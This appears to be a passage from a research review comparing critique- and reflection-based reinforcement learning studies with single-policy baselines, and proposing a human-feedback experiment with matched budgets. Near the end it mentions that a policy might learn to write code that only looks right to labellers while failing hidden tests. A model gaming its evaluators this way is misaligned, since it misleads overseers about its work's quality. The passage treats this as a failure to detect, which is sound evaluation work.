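The table shows where each study's reward came from and how closely its baseline matched the full method. ERL and the self-critique version of Critique-GRPO use one model in both roles, so the last column covers reflections and critiques from any source.

| Study and baseline | Source of the reward | Matched | Not matched | Critique or reflection at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
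| Reflect-RL (Zhou and colleagues), against the same training without reflections | Simulated environments | Starting model, environments, GPT-4's actions | GPT-4's written reasons, a second set of weights, text before each action | Yes |
| ECHO (*No More Stale Feedback*), against GRPO | Official scoring of each environment | Starting model, environments, apparently the number of attempts in a group | One extra attempt, eight critiques, a second trained model, scoring information | Not stated |
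| TAISCORE (Kim and colleagues), against the untrained policy | A gpt-oss-120B judge | Starting model, test prompts | All of the training | No |
| Critique-GRPO (Zhang and colleagues), against GRPO | An answer key, or the critic's verdict in versions with written critiques | Starting model, 4,000 problems, nearly the same GPU time | The critic's knowledge and computing, revisions, changes to the objective | No |
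| ERL (Shi and colleagues), against GRPO | Game simulators and an answer key | Starting model, total attempts per task | Reflections, feedback from earlier attempts, an extra imitation loss | No |

Reflect-RL is the only one of the five that clearly keeps its second model at test time, so Zhou and colleagues could swap in a different reflection model after training and measure the effect. For the same reason, their full system answers with two models while their baseline answers with one. The baseline policy outputs a single token per action, so even a 50-token reflection makes the full system generate about 50 times as much text.

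TAISCORE has the least informative single-policy baseline because that policy was not trained at all. Every other policy learned from revisions guided by a critic. Kim and colleagues did not train a policy directly on the judge's reward, so their results can't show whether critiques make better use of the judge than having it pick the best answer.

The missing baseline could use the same generation and judging budget to train a single policy on pairs of its best and worst answers. One pass of critic training over 6,000 prompts produces 6,000 first answers, 24,000 critiques and 24,000 revisions. Building the DPO pairs takes another 9,000 of each, for a total of 81,000 texts, enough for nine answers to each of 9,000 prompts. The judge makes about 33,000 assessments, enough to score three or four answers per prompt. If the single policy matched the policy trained with TAISCORE, the judge's preferences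 would explain the improvement, and the critic would be a compute-intensive way of passing them on.

### A test with human feedback

None of these five studies trained on live human feedback. In Kim and colleagues' study, three students compared the finished policies, but their judgements weren't used in training. If people supplied the reward, a fair comparison would also have to equalise the time they spent scoring, which would usually be the scarcest resource. ECHO would use that time fairly well, because people would score nine attempts per task instead of GRPO's eight, and the same scores would train both models.

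To find out whether a second model improves RLHF, researchers could train on programming requests, with human labellers who don't see any test results. They would compare four versions of training, all from the same starting model:

- **Single policy:** people compare its answers, and it trains on their preferences.
- **Updated critic:** a separate critic trains alongside the policy, and people compare first answers with revisions without seeing the critiques.
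- **Swapped critiques:** this version also has a critic and revisions, but the policy reads a critique of a different answer to the same request.
- **Self-critique:** one model writes the answers, critiques and revisions.

Each version would get the same labeller hours, generated tokens and number of updates. If labellers explain their choices in writing, every version should be able to learn from the explanations. The single policy could learn to predict them, as in Song and colleagues' feedback modelling. The labellers' judgements should also stay current in every version, because otherwise the critic could gain an advantage from fresher feedback rather than from its advice.

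After training, each policy would answer new requests alone. Hidden tests would check the code, and new labellers would compare the answers without knowing which policy wrote them. If the labellers prefer a policy that fails more tests, it has probably learned to write code that only looks right. For the session request, the tests would include two adjacent expired sessions, a case that a hurried labeller might not think to try.

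If the policy with the updated critic beats the single policy but does no better than the policy with swapped critiques, the gain would come from revising or from general knowledge about the task, not from the critic's diagnosis. If it beats the policy with swapped critiques but only matches self-critique, specific advice helps but a separate model isn't necessary. A second round of tests could keep the critic available after training and let the single policy use the same number of tokens to revise its own answers.

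Such an experiment would need many human comparisons. If one policy truly wins 55% of comparisons, researchers need about 780 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it wins 52%, they need about 4,900. These numbers apply to two particular policies, so researchers would also have to repeat the training to learn whether the method itself is better. Five runs of each of the four versions, with 5,000 human comparisons per run, would need 100,000 comparisons for training alone. At five minutes each, that is more than 8,000 hours of work. Researchers could halve the initial work by starting with only the single policy and the updated critic, then adding the other two versions if the critic gave a clear advantage.
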